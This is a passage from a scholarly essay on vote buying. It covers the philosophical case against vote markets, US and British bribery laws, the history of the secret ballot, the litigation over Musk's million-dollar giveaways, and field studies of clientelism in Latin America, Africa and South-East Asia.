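Lippert-Rasmussen does not want to condemn every vote trade. He imagines another camping trip on which Sociable, Gourmet and Indifferent vote on many things, including dinner and who collects the firewood. Sociable hates walking alone in the woods but hardly cares about dinner. Gourmet cares a lot about dinner and little about firewood. They agree that Gourmet will decide how they both vote on dinner, and Sociable will decide how they both vote on firewood. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is arguably permissible because both are still trying to get the decisions that matter most to them, and neither receives a private reward.

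Indifferent might disagree if he has even a mild preference about dinner and firewood, because the other two always vote together and he can no longer affect either decision. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that one person can lose every vote even without trading. He thinks the right response is to make sure that everyone wins sometimes or is compensated, not to ban swaps. This is reasonable, but a trade can leave a third person with no influence even when it meets his requirement.

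In his second example, the campers use money instead of votes. Each camper gets the same sum, which can be spent only on influencing decisions, and the option that receives the most money wins. If Gourmet puts $12 on fish for dinner and the other two put $5 each on meat, they eat fish. Because the campers can't keep the money, they have no private reason to back an option they dislike.

These sums work like the vote credits in *Impartiality and democracy*. *Impartiality and democracy* objects that people would spend their credits on questions that affect them personally, so elections would lose the judgments of people with nothing at stake. A non-smoker who would have voted thoughtfully on a cigarette tax might save her credits for a question about her own street. Lippert-Rasmussen's argument gives no reason to object to this, since all the non-smoker's ballots would express her real opinions.

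He also accepts vote selling by shareholders. A company already gives more votes to people who buy more shares, and its investors are there to make money, so they don't expect one another to vote as political equals.

### Rain, friendship and payment for the same vote

The hardest cases are those in which voters take money but still vote according to their own opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* asks what could be wrong with paying a well-informed person to vote her conscience. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that nothing is wrong with it, because his argument is compatible with paying people to turn out.

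Ruth, who took $50 to vote for the honest candidate for sheriff, is a less certain case. She did not vote against her opinion, so she met the requirement as Lippert-Rasmussen usually states it. But he also says that a vote should be based on the voter's opinion, and a person who votes only for the reward may fail that standard even if she agrees with the buyer. He deliberately leaves such voters aside. A sensible test would be whether Ruth would still have kept the $50 and voted for the candidate if she had changed her mind about him. If so, her vote did not depend on her opinion.

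The choice between the two standards matters more for voters who have no opinion. The encyclopedia also imagines paying indifferent people to vote for women's rights. The weaker standard permits this sale because these voters have no view to vote against, even though the buyer's opinion then counts several times. To condemn a market among indifferent voters, Lippert-Rasmussen would need the stronger standard, which requires a ballot to express the voter's view.

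Lippert-Rasmussen describes Jon, a voter in Scotland who must decide whether to walk to the polls in torrential rain. If Jon stays at home, his wish to keep dry has mattered more than his opinion, but rain won't make him vote for the side he opposes, and it has no attitude towards him. If a buyer pays him to stay at home, his opinion also goes uncounted, but the buyer has treated it as an obstacle to remove.

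A person may vote against his own opinion to please a friend. Suppose Seller votes for bows because he admires Buyer and wants his approval. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that this may be just as bad as voting for money, but he argues that the law could treat the two differently because a ban on sales is easier to enforce without prying into people's motives, and because sales are more likely to change results and harm particular groups. If the state could punish approval-seeking votes fairly and without drawbacks, he sees no objection to a small fine.

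He can therefore reply consistently to Brennan and Jaworski's example of Mary and Natalie. On his view, if Mary preferred the Republicans, she should not have voted the Democratic ticket, whether for $100 or as a favour. Many people will find it hard to believe that the favour was wrong, which gives them less reason to accept his argument. He thinks individual sales are typically wrong for the reason he gives, but he does not try to prove it. His case against legalisation is that a market would make voters much less likely to relate as equals, though he does not claim that they always do so now.

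### If everyone agreed to allow sales

If the three campers had agreed on their first evening that anyone could sell their vote, Upright would seem to have much less to complain about when Buyer pays Seller. Perhaps the sale in the original story was wrong only because everyone had assumed that no one would pay for votes.

Lippert-Rasmussen finds this challenge powerful if everybody understood what they were agreeing to. He is inclined to think that people could withdraw such consent at any time, as they can withdraw consent to sex, but his main reply is about how the campers agreed to allow vote selling. If they sold votes while making that decision, a camper could reasonably reject the outcome. Otherwise, the permission to sell votes gets its authority from a decision made without vote selling.

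He also argues that a ban on sales binds even a camper who never agreed to it, whereas a decision made with bought votes binds only people who agreed to allow them. A defender of vote markets could answer that this assumes what is in dispute. Upright's reaction supports Lippert-Rasmussen, but it may depend on Upright's having expected an ordinary vote.

The challenge has little practical force in a country, because millions of adults would all have to agree, and so would every citizen who later reached voting age. If a majority legalised vote selling, the people who voted against legalisation would not have consented.

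### Doubts about social equality

Lippert-Rasmussen's argument seems to have drawn no direct published reply, but philosophers have questioned the account of democracy it takes from Kolodny. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that unequal political power is not in itself a form of social inequality, although the two may often go together. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy*, asks whether Kolodny has adequately explained why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. If these critics are right, Lippert-Rasmussen loses some of his support. He can still appeal to the camping trip, since a reader can think the sale was wrong without accepting Kolodny's theory.

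He has since raised a difficulty himself. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account* that relational egalitarians face a dilemma if they want relational equality to explain both what justice requires and why democracy is valuable. The case against vote markets relies mainly on the claim about democracy, so it might still hold even if they had to give up the claim about justice.

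Kolodny thinks republicans like Philip Pettit, who want people to be free from domination, should instead want nobody to be subordinate to anyone else. Pettit (2026) defends the republican ideal against him in *Domination and Subordination*. Neither ideal applies very well to a single sale. Buyer gets his way once, and Upright might buy a vote and get his way next week, so it is hard to call either of them the other's master or superior. Lippert-Rasmussen can still say that they failed to treat each other as equals, but a single failure seems much less serious than a lasting hierarchy. The complaint would be stronger if the same people bought the votes in every election.

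## Legal bans and the secret ballot

The police rarely see a vote being sold, and the buyer and seller usually both want to keep the deal quiet. Most countries therefore rely on both criminal law and the secret ballot, which prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted.

### What the law forbids

Two sections of the U.S. Code prohibit vote buying. *Expenditures to influence voting* forbids paying someone to vote, to withhold a vote, or to vote for or against a candidate, and section 10307(c) of Title 52 forbids payment for voting or for registering to vote. In Britain, section 113 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids paying people to vote or to refrain from voting, including with a reward given afterwards. All three laws punish the seller as well as the buyer.

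| Payment for | US Code, Title 18, section 597 | US Code, Title 52, section 10307(c) | Britain, section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for a particular candidate | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Turning out | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Staying at home | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Registering | Not mentioned | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Longest prison term | Two years | Five years | One year |

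Under federal law, someone who pays an opponent to stay home risks a shorter sentence than someone who pays a supporter to vote, although each payment changes the margin by one vote.

According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, the payment under section 10307(c) can be anything with monetary value, including liquor, food stamps or a chance in a lottery. The payment need not concern a federal race, as long as a federal candidate's name is on the ballot, and prosecutors have used the statute against people who bought votes for sheriff, county judge and school board. Ruth, who took $50 to vote for the honest candidate for sheriff, could be guilty if a candidate for Congress was on the same ballot, even though she cast the vote she thought best.

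Free rides to the polls and paid time off are legal because they make voting easier for people who have already decided to vote. Payment for campaign work is legal too, but a jury may decide that the work was a pretence. In 2008 Starbucks promised a free coffee to anyone who had voted, then removed the legal problem by extending the offer to anyone who asked.

The manual bases the ban on three ideas: people are free not to vote, voters have a right not to have their votes diluted by bought ballots, and an election should not become a contest over who can pay the most voters. The second idea concerns harm to other voters, and the third is close to the inequality argument. None is about protecting the seller, which fits the penalties. A law meant to protect someone like Grace, who sold her vote because she was hungry, would probably not make her liable to five years in prison.

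Other countries enforce similar bans, and in 2026 there were vote-buying prosecutions in Armenia and Israel.

### When a promise counts as a bribe

A broad enough ban on offering voters money would cover ordinary campaign promises. Kentucky's courts read their state's ban this way, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982).

In August 1979, while Carl Brown was running for county commissioner, his running mate promised at a televised press conference that the two of them would lower commissioners' salaries and save taxpayers $36,000 over their first term. Under Kentucky case law, a candidate who offered to serve for less than the legal salary was bribing voters, because the offer would cut their taxes. Brown learned this and withdrew the promise four days later. He won by 10,151 votes. About 177,500 people had voted in the race, so the alleged bribe came to roughly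 20 cents per voter. The loser, Earl Hartlage, sued to have the election declared void, and a state appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice William Brennan accepted that a state may ban vote buying, because no real democracy "entrusts the selection of leaders to a process of auction or barter". He added that an offer to buy a vote isn't protected as free speech just because it consists of words. But he thought Brown's promise was very different from such an offer. Brown made it openly, so his opponent could criticise it. The money would have come from public funds, after officials had approved the change in good faith, rather than from Brown's pocket. It would have benefited every taxpayer, including those who voted for Hartlage. And Brown would have owed it only if he won, so it depended on the majority's decision and not on how any particular person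 voted.

The last difference seems the most important, because it means a promise gives each voter far less reason to change her vote than a bribe does.

Federal law also makes it a crime to promise someone a federal job, contract or other benefit as a reward for supporting a candidate. A candidate may promise to hire a thousand more park rangers, but she may not promise Mary one of the jobs in return for supporting her. Public funds would pay the salary in both cases, so the source of the money seems to matter less than whether the job depends on what Mary does for the candidate.

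Brennan declined to give a general test. He said the size of the audience and the nature of the group that would benefit might matter in other cases. A promise to halve the taxes of everyone whose name begins with A to M would be one of the harder cases.

### How secrecy enforces the ban

Suppose a party agent pays 100 people $12 each to vote for the mayor, and all of them prefer the challenger. If he can see their ballots, he pays only for votes he receives, at $12 each. If the ballots are secret, some sellers will take the money and vote for the challenger anyway. If three-quarters of the sellers do this, he has spent $1,200 on 25 votes, or $48 each. That price may deter him even if he does not fear the police.

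Secrecy raises the price of a vote but doesn't always prevent a sale. Some sellers keep their word because they feel bound by it, and others because they fear the buyer's agent will find out if they don't. Still, secrecy lets the state discourage sales without detecting them. It also explains Taylor's point that a working vote market needs help from public institutions.

Ballot secrecy protects voters only if they cannot give it up. If Grace were free to show her ballot, the agent could refuse to pay until she did, and her landlord could become suspicious if she kept it hidden. For this reason the Wisconsin Legislature has made it a felony for a voter to show anyone her marked ballot or to mark it so that it can be identified as hers. Asking someone to show how they voted is also an offence. The rule is severe for a citizen who is just proud of her vote, and it sacrifices the public accountability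 that Mill wanted from open voting. But it lets Grace tell the agent and the landlord that she is not allowed to show them her ballot.

### Britain, New York and Chile

Before 1872, British voters stated their choices aloud and officials wrote them down in poll books. In the United States, parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colours, so a party worker could see whether a man carried the party's ballot to the box. In 1856 the Australian colonies introduced an official ballot, which the government printed with all the candidates listed and voters marked in private. By 1896 nearly nine in ten American states had adopted some version of this ballot.

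Britain's Ballot Act of 1872 did not end bribery. After the general election of 1880, royal commissions found extensive corruption in several boroughs. Parliament responded with the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883, which capped what candidates could spend and increased the penalties. Mill had called for a spending limit more than twenty years earlier. Candidates' declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to about £1 million in 1885.

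The cap probably helped. But declared spending included much besides bribes, and the electorate nearly doubled between the two elections, which would have made bribing a useful share of voters more expensive anyway. The British record is better evidence that secrecy was not enough to stop bribery than of how much either law achieved.

Vote buyers in New York changed their method after the state introduced a secret ballot in 1890. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports of rural corruption there in their 1981 article *Turnout and Rural Corruption*. Before 1890, the reports were mostly of parties paying people to vote for them. Afterwards, reports of parties paying opponents to stay at home became much more common. One politician of the time explained that nobody could tell how a man voted once he was in the booth, but a man who stayed at home had plainly earned his money.

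Paying an opponent to stay at home was a worse bargain for the buyer than paying him to switch, since it moves the margin only half as far. The secret ballot therefore made corruption less efficient even where it did not end it. It also gave parties a reason to reduce turnout. Jac Heckelman estimated in 1995 that the secret ballot lowered turnout in elections for state governor by about seven percentage points, which may reflect both payments to stay at home and the loss of voters who had turned out only for the money.

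Chile provides clearer evidence. Until 1958, Chilean parties printed their own ballots, and landlords could hand them to the workers living on their estates and make sure they used them. In *Land and Power* (2008), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson compared districts where many workers depended on landlords in this way with districts where few did. Before 1958, right-wing parties, which the landlords favoured, did noticeably better in the first group. That difference disappeared after Chile introduced an official secret ballot.

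In a later study, Baland and Robinson found that the loss of political control reduced land prices by about 26% where these relationships were most common. Buyers of an estate had apparently been paying for its workers' votes as well as its land. A general change in Chilean politics is unlikely to explain the difference between districts, since it should have affected both groups. However, the workers gave their votes in return for a job and a home they could not easily replace, which is closer to Grace's position with her landlord than to a cash sale between strangers.

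Simple comparisons of elections before and after the secret ballot may overstate its effect on vote buying. In *From Open to Secret Ballot* (2017), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied when western European countries and American states adopted the secret ballot. They found that adoption was more likely as incomes, education and urban populations grew, and they argue that these changes had already made votes too expensive to buy in large numbers. If so, some of the decline in vote buying would have happened without secrecy, and politicians may have accepted secrecy partly because they had less to lose from it. The Chilean result is less open to this objection because all the districts changed their ballots at the same time.

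### What secrecy leaves exposed

A secret ballot hides how people vote but not whether they do. In many American states, anyone can look up who voted in a past election, so a buyer can easily check whether an opponent stayed home or a supporter turned out. Legislatures can ban paying people to vote or to stay home, as the federal and British laws do, but ballot secrecy does not help enforce that part of the ban.

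Postal voters do not use a booth, so a buyer can watch a voter fill in a ballot at her kitchen table and post it for her. Mill feared this when he opposed voting at home. The Justice Department's manual describes a case in which a woman had people sign their absentee ballot forms and then told them how to vote, sometimes without saying who the candidates were. According to the manual, old, ill and poor voters are frequent targets of such schemes and often do not know that anyone has used their ballots.

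Postal voting also helps people who are ill, disabled or away from home, so abolishing it to prevent sales would make it harder for them to vote. Estonia deals with the same problem in its online elections by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote, so a buyer who watches someone vote cannot know whether she will change her vote later.

A voter with a mobile phone can undo the secrecy of the booth by photographing her ballot and sending the picture to a buyer. Italy banned phones and cameras from voting booths in 2008 for this reason. New Hampshire banned people from publishing pictures of their marked ballots, but in 2016, in *Rideout v. Gardner*, a federal appeals court held that the ban violated freedom of speech. The state had not shown that anyone was using such pictures to sell votes. However, the shortage of known cases does not show that photographs are harmless,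 because few buyers would want their evidence published. A photograph is also imperfect proof of a vote, since a voter can take one, tell an official that she made a mistake and ask for a new ballot.

### Musk's million-dollar cheques

The best-known recent dispute over vote buying concerned payments that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, offered in public, and it did not depend on any of these gaps. In October 2024 his political action committee, America PAC, circulated a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments in seven states where the presidential election was close. It offered $47, and later $100, to registered voters who signed or who persuaded others to sign. On 19 October Musk announced that each day until the election, one randomly chosen signer would also receive $1 million.

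Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk is being sued for allegedly not paying swing state voters*, reports Hasen's view that Musk's offer to people who signed his petition was illegal vote buying because only registered voters could take part. Unregistered people had to register to collect, and federal law forbids payment for registering. The Justice Department's statement that a lottery chance counts as payment supports this argument. But most people who signed had probably registered long before and did nothing for the money except sign.

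Like Musk, the company behind the game Cards Against Humanity tested the law that autumn. It offered to pay people who had not voted in the previous presidential election if they made a plan to vote and posted an insult to Donald Trump (Votebeat, 2024). The company appears to have dropped the offer after experts questioned whether it was legal.

Prosecutors in Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Musk's giveaway as an illegal lottery. A representative of America PAC testified that the committee did not choose the winners at random. According to InternetUA's *Суд не повірив у випадковість* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the litigation, he said it chose people who would make good spokespeople, based on factors such as their personal stories, political views and social media activity. The judge ruled that the prosecutors had not proved their case. The payments continued until election day, and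 eighteen people received $1 million each.

That defence later let signers claim that Musk had deceived them about the draw. Two of them brought proposed class actions in Texas. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Musk to testify under oath (Stempel 2026, *Elon Musk ordered to testify in election lottery cases*). In August the district judge, Robert Pitman, allowed a fraud claim to proceed but dismissed a claim for breach of contract. On 15 October the parties told the court that they had settled, but they did not publish the terms (Levine 2026, *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit*).

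Three other voters had sued in Pennsylvania in May 2025, saying that America PAC had not paid them for signatures and referrals. They estimated that it owed signers more than $5 million. In answer to an earlier suit, America PAC had said it was committed to paying for every legitimate signature. Someone who sold a vote and wasn't paid could not bring such a claim, because courts do not enforce illegal bargains.

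Musk used the same method in Wisconsin in 2025, when voters were choosing a judge for the state's Supreme Court. America PAC offered $100 for signing a petition against "activist judges". On 27 March, five days before the election, Musk posted about an event in Green Bay open only to people who had already voted. He said he would hand over two cheques for $1 million each "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote." NBC 26's *no charges for musk in election bribe case* reports that a second post, about 12 hours later, said the event was for people who had signed the petition and the money would go to two spokespeople for it.

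Wisconsin's attorney general sued to stop the payments, but the state courts refused to block them. Musk handed over the two cheques on 30 March, and a third Wisconsin voter also received $1 million. He and groups he supported spent at least $20 million on the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, who lost by 10 percentage points.

In July 2026, the Wisconsin Elections Commission, which has three Democratic and three Republican members, considered two complaints from voters. It voted 5–1 that there was probable cause to believe Musk had broken the state's bribery law (Bauer 2026, *Elon Musk’s $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election*). The commission objected to the first post, saying it offered people $1 million to induce them to vote. It sent the case to the local district attorney, who had a conflict of interest, so the case passed to Tim Gruenke, a Democratic prosecutor from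 another county.

On 25 August Gruenke announced that he would not charge Musk. He said no jury would convict after considering Musk's intent, the second post and the fact that nobody received anything for voting (ABC News, *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says*, 2026). He called it "a simple case of a poorly worded statement" that Musk had corrected. According to Redman's *Crowley says he's 'befuddled' by decision not to charge Musk* (2026), Gruenke also thought the first post was ambiguous about who would get the money. Gruenke said he routinely let campaigns of both parties correct possible violations.

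This is a reasonable forecast of what a jury would do. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the commission needed only probable cause, so the two decisions do not contradict each other. But the fact that nobody was paid for voting is a weaker defence under the statute, because Wisconsin forbids offering or promising money to induce people to vote, as well as paying it. It also forbids rewarding people because they have voted. If the first post was such an offer, the offence had already been committed when the post was withdrawn.

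Gruenke's remark that the case would be simple without the famous name and large sums is also questionable. A shopkeeper's offer of a free doughnut is unlikely to bring many voters to the polls. A chance at $1 million could bring far more, and few people except the very rich can offer one. Under the inequality argument, the size of the offer is a reason to take it more seriously.

### Paying for a signature

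The two Green Bay posts set different conditions for attending. Someone who signed the petition but did not vote could not attend under the first post but could under the second. The same comparison makes the 2024 petition look worse, because a person who signed without being registered would not have been paid. A legislature could test such offers by asking whether someone would still receive the money if she did everything required except register or vote. This test would not require it to determine Musk's intent.

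Musk's lawyers argued that the payments promoted a movement against activist judges and were protected as free speech. The First Amendment may protect the payments if they were for signatures, but under *Brown v. Hartlage* it does not protect an offer to pay for votes, even one made in a social media post.

Paying for a signature on a petition like Musk's is also less objectionable on most of the grounds for banning vote sales. The petition had no legal force, so the signers were not using power over their fellow citizens, and Mill's argument about public trust does not apply. They could still vote in secret for either candidate. America PAC got publicity and a list of likely supporters whom it could later urge to vote. A rich campaign can buy those in other ways, such as advertising and paid canvassers, which raise the same worry about unequal influence.

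Wisconsin's bribery law already covers votes as well as signatures on nomination papers, which help put candidates on the ballot. In 2025 Democratic legislators proposed extending the law to payments for signing petitions during an election, but the bills failed without a hearing, according to Wisconsin Watch. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a rule that depends on the payer's intent, though it would also stop payments that had no effect on whether anyone voted.

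The courts may still decide which payments Wisconsin's present law forbids. The Wisconsin Democracy Campaign, a watchdog group, and two voters have sued Musk, America PAC and another group he funds. According to JURIST's *Wisconsin elections panel finds probable cause*, they allege bribery, an unauthorised lottery, conspiracy and public nuisance, and want the court to forbid similar payments in future elections. The suit was still pending in late August 2026, after Gruenke closed the criminal case.

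## What studies of vote buying in modern democracies have found

Researchers study illegal vote sales mainly by asking voters and party workers about them. Most studies come from Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia, where many parties hand out cash or food before elections. Much of this work is about clientelism, in which parties give individuals benefits in return for political support, often over many years. Golden argues in *Accidental Cumulation in Studies of Clientelism, Vote Buying, and Governance* that the research has mainly uncovered new facts and given few new answers to established questions.

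### Counting sales that people hide

People who have sold their votes may not admit it to an interviewer, so researchers can use a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to admit it. They show a random half of respondents a list of ordinary campaign activities and ask how many they experienced, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus an offer of a gift in return for a vote. If the first group's average answer is 2.00 and the second group's is 2.24, about 24% of people received such an offer, though researchers can't tell which people did.

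Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues (2012), in *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias*, used this method in a national survey after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. They estimated that campaigns had offered 24% of registered voters a gift or service for their votes. Only 2% reported such an offer when interviewers asked directly, so a survey that relied on the direct question would have greatly underestimated the practice.

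People are more open about selling their votes where they feel less shame about it. Khemani (2013), in *Buying Votes Vs. Supplying Public Services*, analysed a 2010 survey of 1,200 mothers of young children in 30 municipalities of one Philippine province. Asked directly, 18% said someone had offered them money for their vote. Of these, 84% said they took it, and 51% of those who took it said they voted for the candidate who paid. About 8% of all the women thus reported taking money and voting as the buyer wanted, though some of them may have preferred that candidate anyway.

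The largest survey comes from Uganda, where the same president has ruled since 1986 but races for parliament are fairly competitive. For *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (2024), Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues interviewed 28,454 villagers after the 2016 general election. In the comparison areas, 28% of people had received cash from incumbents and 15% from challengers.

The price of a vote varies with the office. *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2014) reports that in Sorsogon City in the Philippines in 2013, candidates for mayor typically paid 250 to 500 pesos a vote, or about $6 to $12, while candidates for the city council paid between 50 cents and $2.50. An earlier study cited by Blattman and colleagues put the median price in Uganda in 2011 at five times the average daily income.

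These prices are well above the few cents that a seller might accept if she cared only about the result of a large election, perhaps because many people dislike voting against their convictions. Buyers pay even more for each vote they gain, since some recipients vote as they please and others would have supported the buyer anyway.

### Supporters, waverers and the poor

The political scientist Susan Stokes argued in 2005, using survey data from Argentina, that parties do best to pay voters who are mildly opposed to them, since loyal supporters would vote for them anyway. Simeon Nichter replied in 2008 that a loyal supporter may not vote at all. He thought the Argentine evidence better fitted turnout buying, in which parties pay their supporters to vote.

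In Sorsogon City, Hicken and colleagues found that campaigns paid likely supporters first and uncommitted voters next, and spent little on people who favoured a rival. Campaign workers brought each household packets marked with the voters' names and recorded who accepted. Most voters heard from only one candidate. In a laboratory experiment by Kamei, some participants playing candidates made their best offers to swing voters, others to loyal voters, and a few to opposition supporters.

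The inequality argument applies to paying supporters to turn out, because the richer party can bring out more of its supporters. Lippert-Rasmussen's objection to vote markets does not cover these payments.

Studies generally find that poor voters are more likely to sell their votes, but buyers also look for other qualities. Hicken and colleagues describe research in rural Paraguay in which Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter used an experiment to measure how readily people returned favours. Parties had directed their payments to the people who did so most readily. According to Apolitical's *Debunking 4 myths about vote buying*, Philippine campaign workers can often identify such people too, but prefer to pay people with many local connections, whose friends and neighbours can tell the campaign how they behaved at the polls.

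### Why sellers keep a bargain that nobody can enforce

Candidates usually buy votes through brokers, local agents who distribute benefits for a party and check that recipients vote as promised. After Uganda's 2016 election, Blattman and colleagues surveyed 438 brokers. Most were well known in their communities, and 73% were confident that people who took their gifts voted as agreed.

Some brokers had reason to be confident. In the same survey, 28% said they had cast ballots for recipients who pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could go into the booth with them. In the Philippines, a group of mayors told Khemani that voters had to bring back a carbon copy of their ballot to be paid. But brokers have a reason to exaggerate, since candidates hire them to deliver votes.

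Often nobody checks how sellers vote, and they comply because they feel they should. People in Ugandan focus groups said that money "softens people's hearts". Kamei's experiment suggests that buyers rely on a similar sense of obligation even among strangers. His candidates bought votes although the ballot was secret, they could not monitor voters, and the two sides would not meet again.

Other sellers comply because they are afraid. *Carrots and sticks*, a study of Guatemala's 2011 elections, used two list experiments and interviews with politicians to compare vote buying with intimidation. It argues that brokers sometimes threaten voters because threats cost less than gifts, especially where brokers are unlikely to be reported. An offer of money may also make a voter doubt that her ballot is secret. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy* models a voter who does not know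 whether a politician can find out how she voted. If he offers to pay her, she may conclude that he can, since otherwise he would be wasting his money.

This explanation does not fit every country. More than 90% of the women in Khemani's survey believed their vote was secret, yet about half of those who took money said they voted for the candidate who paid. They seem more likely to have done so out of obligation, or because they already preferred that candidate, than out of fear.

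A party can also get around the secret ballot by rewarding groups. Stokes described an Argentine party worker who received ten small bags of food to win over 40 voters. In *Pivotal Patronage*, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2009) cite this case as a sign that gifts to individuals cannot explain all the support such parties get. They show mathematically how a party could win votes by offering a prize to whichever area supports it most.

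Suppose a party promises a well to whichever of three equally sized villages gives it the most votes. One woman dislikes the party but cannot stop it from winning, and everyone else is going to vote for it. If she votes for it too, the villages tie and hers has a one in three chance of getting the well; otherwise her village has no chance. If the well is worth $300 to her, she has an expected gain of $100 from voting for a party she opposes.

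Her vote is pivotal in the contest for the well, even though it is not pivotal in the election. The party does not need to see her ballot, because officials publish the total for each village. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita say Lee Kuan Yew used the same method as a punishment in Singapore, taking public housing benefits away from districts that did not support him overwhelmingly. Mixing ballots from several villages before counting them would make this method harder to use, but it would also make it harder for local people to check the count.

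### Whether the money changes results

Buying votes in a real election to study the effects would be unethical, so Vicente's *Is Vote Buying Effective?* examines a campaign against vote buying during the July 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off West Africa. According to his *Fieldwork in São Tomé and Príncipe (West Africa)*, the National Electoral Commission sponsored the campaign in 40 census areas as a randomised experiment, and his team carried out 1,034 household interviews. Canvassers explained that vote buying was illegal and asked people to follow their conscience even if they had taken money.

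Green reports in a brief also called *Is Vote Buying Effective?* that the campaign lowered turnout by 3 to 6 percentage points. It also reduced the challenger's support and increased the incumbent's, each by nearly 4%. Vicente adds in *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, written for the International Growth Centre, that candidates bought fewer votes where the campaign ran and paid less for them. He infers that vote buying normally raises turnout and helps challengers compete with incumbents, who have other favours to offer.

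This evidence is indirect, because Vicente observed the effects of leaflets and conversations, not of payments. A leaflet about bribery might stop some people from voting by making them think worse of politicians. But the effects appeared in official results as well as interviews, so they do not depend on what people were willing to tell a researcher.

Surveys covering many elections give more reason to doubt that vote buying works. Jenny Guardado and Leonard Wantchekon examined 17 elections in sub-Saharan Africa and 20 in Latin America for *Do gifts buy votes?* (2023). People who had received gifts were more likely to vote in only 11 of the 37 elections, and the gifts could have given a party a visible advantage in very few. In an earlier review, however, Vicente and Wantchekon had written that vote buying seemed to be effective.

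In Democratic Audit's *Do election handouts actually ‘buy’ votes?* (2018), Guardado and Wantchekon acknowledge the objection that calculating politicians would not waste their money. They suggest that secret ballots let recipients vote as they please, and that rival parties often pay the same people. A party might then have to keep paying to avoid falling behind, even if nobody gained from the contest.

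Turnout is also a poor test of whether payments work when parties pay some people to vote and others to stay at home. Suppose a party pays ten supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, and ten opponents to stay at home who would otherwise have voted. If everyone complies, the party's lead grows by 20 votes, but turnout does not change. A survey that records only whether people received a gift would show no effect on turnout. Guardado and Wantchekon's results are a good reason to doubt that handouts usually decide national elections, but they do not show that most payments fail.

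### What happens when poor voters become more secure

In the dry north-east of Brazil, many poor families ask local politicians for help with water, medicine or hospital treatment. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested whether these families would depend less on politicians if they were less exposed to drought. A Brazilian organisation built household tanks, each of which held up to 16,000 litres of water, for families that the researchers chose at random. The sample had 1,308 families, of which 615 were in the group assigned tanks, according to Figueiredo, in *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?*

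During the 2012 municipal elections and the year after, people in that group were 3.0 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for a private benefit, a fall of 17%. Almost all the change came from people who had probably already been in a clientelist relationship, such as those who talked to a local politician at least once a month outside the campaign. Their requests fell by 10.9 points, or 38%. The fall remained when Bobonis and colleagues left out requests for water, so it did not happen only because people with tanks no longer needed water from the mayor.

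Rain had a similar effect. Requests rose by 2.3 points where rainfall was lower by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation.

The tanks also affected votes. Bobonis and colleagues knew which electronic voting machine each person used, so they could compare machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of people with tanks. They estimated that a tank made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor who was seeking re-election. People who could cope with a drought probably felt less need to keep the mayor's goodwill. If they had instead given the mayor credit for the tanks, his support should have risen. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues note in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that another team later reproduced the results.

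This is the best evidence that need makes voters depend on politicians, and it supports Satz's view that the remedy for vulnerability is to make people less vulnerable. It does not directly test vote selling. The researchers counted requests for help, which a politician might grant without asking for anything, and most of the effect was on long relationships. People in this region often show loyalty by publicly declaring support for a candidate, because electronic voting makes it hard to prove how they voted. If their candidate loses, the winner may refuse to help them, and taking that risk makes their promise of support believable.

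The relationship works like insurance. A family supports the mayor, and the mayor pays for medicine when someone falls ill. This arrangement also gives the mayor a reason to oppose a good public clinic, because the family would then need him less.

### Government after the votes are bought

Khemani studied Philippine municipalities because their elected governments run basic health services for mothers and children, so she could compare how politicians won elections with what they did in office. Where more women reported vote buying, municipal records showed fewer health workers and health projects, and more children were severely underweight.

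Khemani found that vote buying and bad health were still related when she took into account poverty, which might explain both. She found no similar shortage of road projects or of aid to particular households, which politicians can more easily direct to their supporters. If generally bad conditions explained the relationship, these should have been scarce too.

Khemani cautions that she found a correlation, and that her results do not show that reducing vote buying would improve health services. Politicians who rely on personal favours may both buy votes and neglect clinics. She also found less vote buying where the mayor's family owned much of the land or employed many people. Such a family may not need to pay for votes, since it can offer or withhold jobs and land, as Chilean landlords once did. A low rate of vote buying therefore does not always mean that elections are free.

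Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a payment from the effect of the kind of politician who makes it. In *Value for money?*, Leight, Foarta and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in the United States and Kenya in which some participants acted as voters and could punish a politician who took money for himself. Voters were less willing to punish the same politician if he had paid them. The effect was larger when he paid many voters, and he responded by taking more.

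Karlan worried that a candidate who has paid for a vote will feel she owes the voter nothing more. Leight and colleagues found a matching change in the voters, who seem to have felt they owed the politician some leniency. This would be a reason to object to vote buying even if the payments never changed who won. However, the sums and setting were artificial, and a real voter who has lost a clinic may be angrier than a participant who has lost part of a small payment.

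### Campaigns against vote buying

Before the 2013 elections, Hicken and colleagues invited one randomly chosen group of voters in Sorsogon City to promise not to take money, and another to promise to vote according to conscience even if they took it. A third group received no invitation. The researchers then looked for vote-switching, defined as voting for someone other than the candidate a person had rated highest several weeks earlier.

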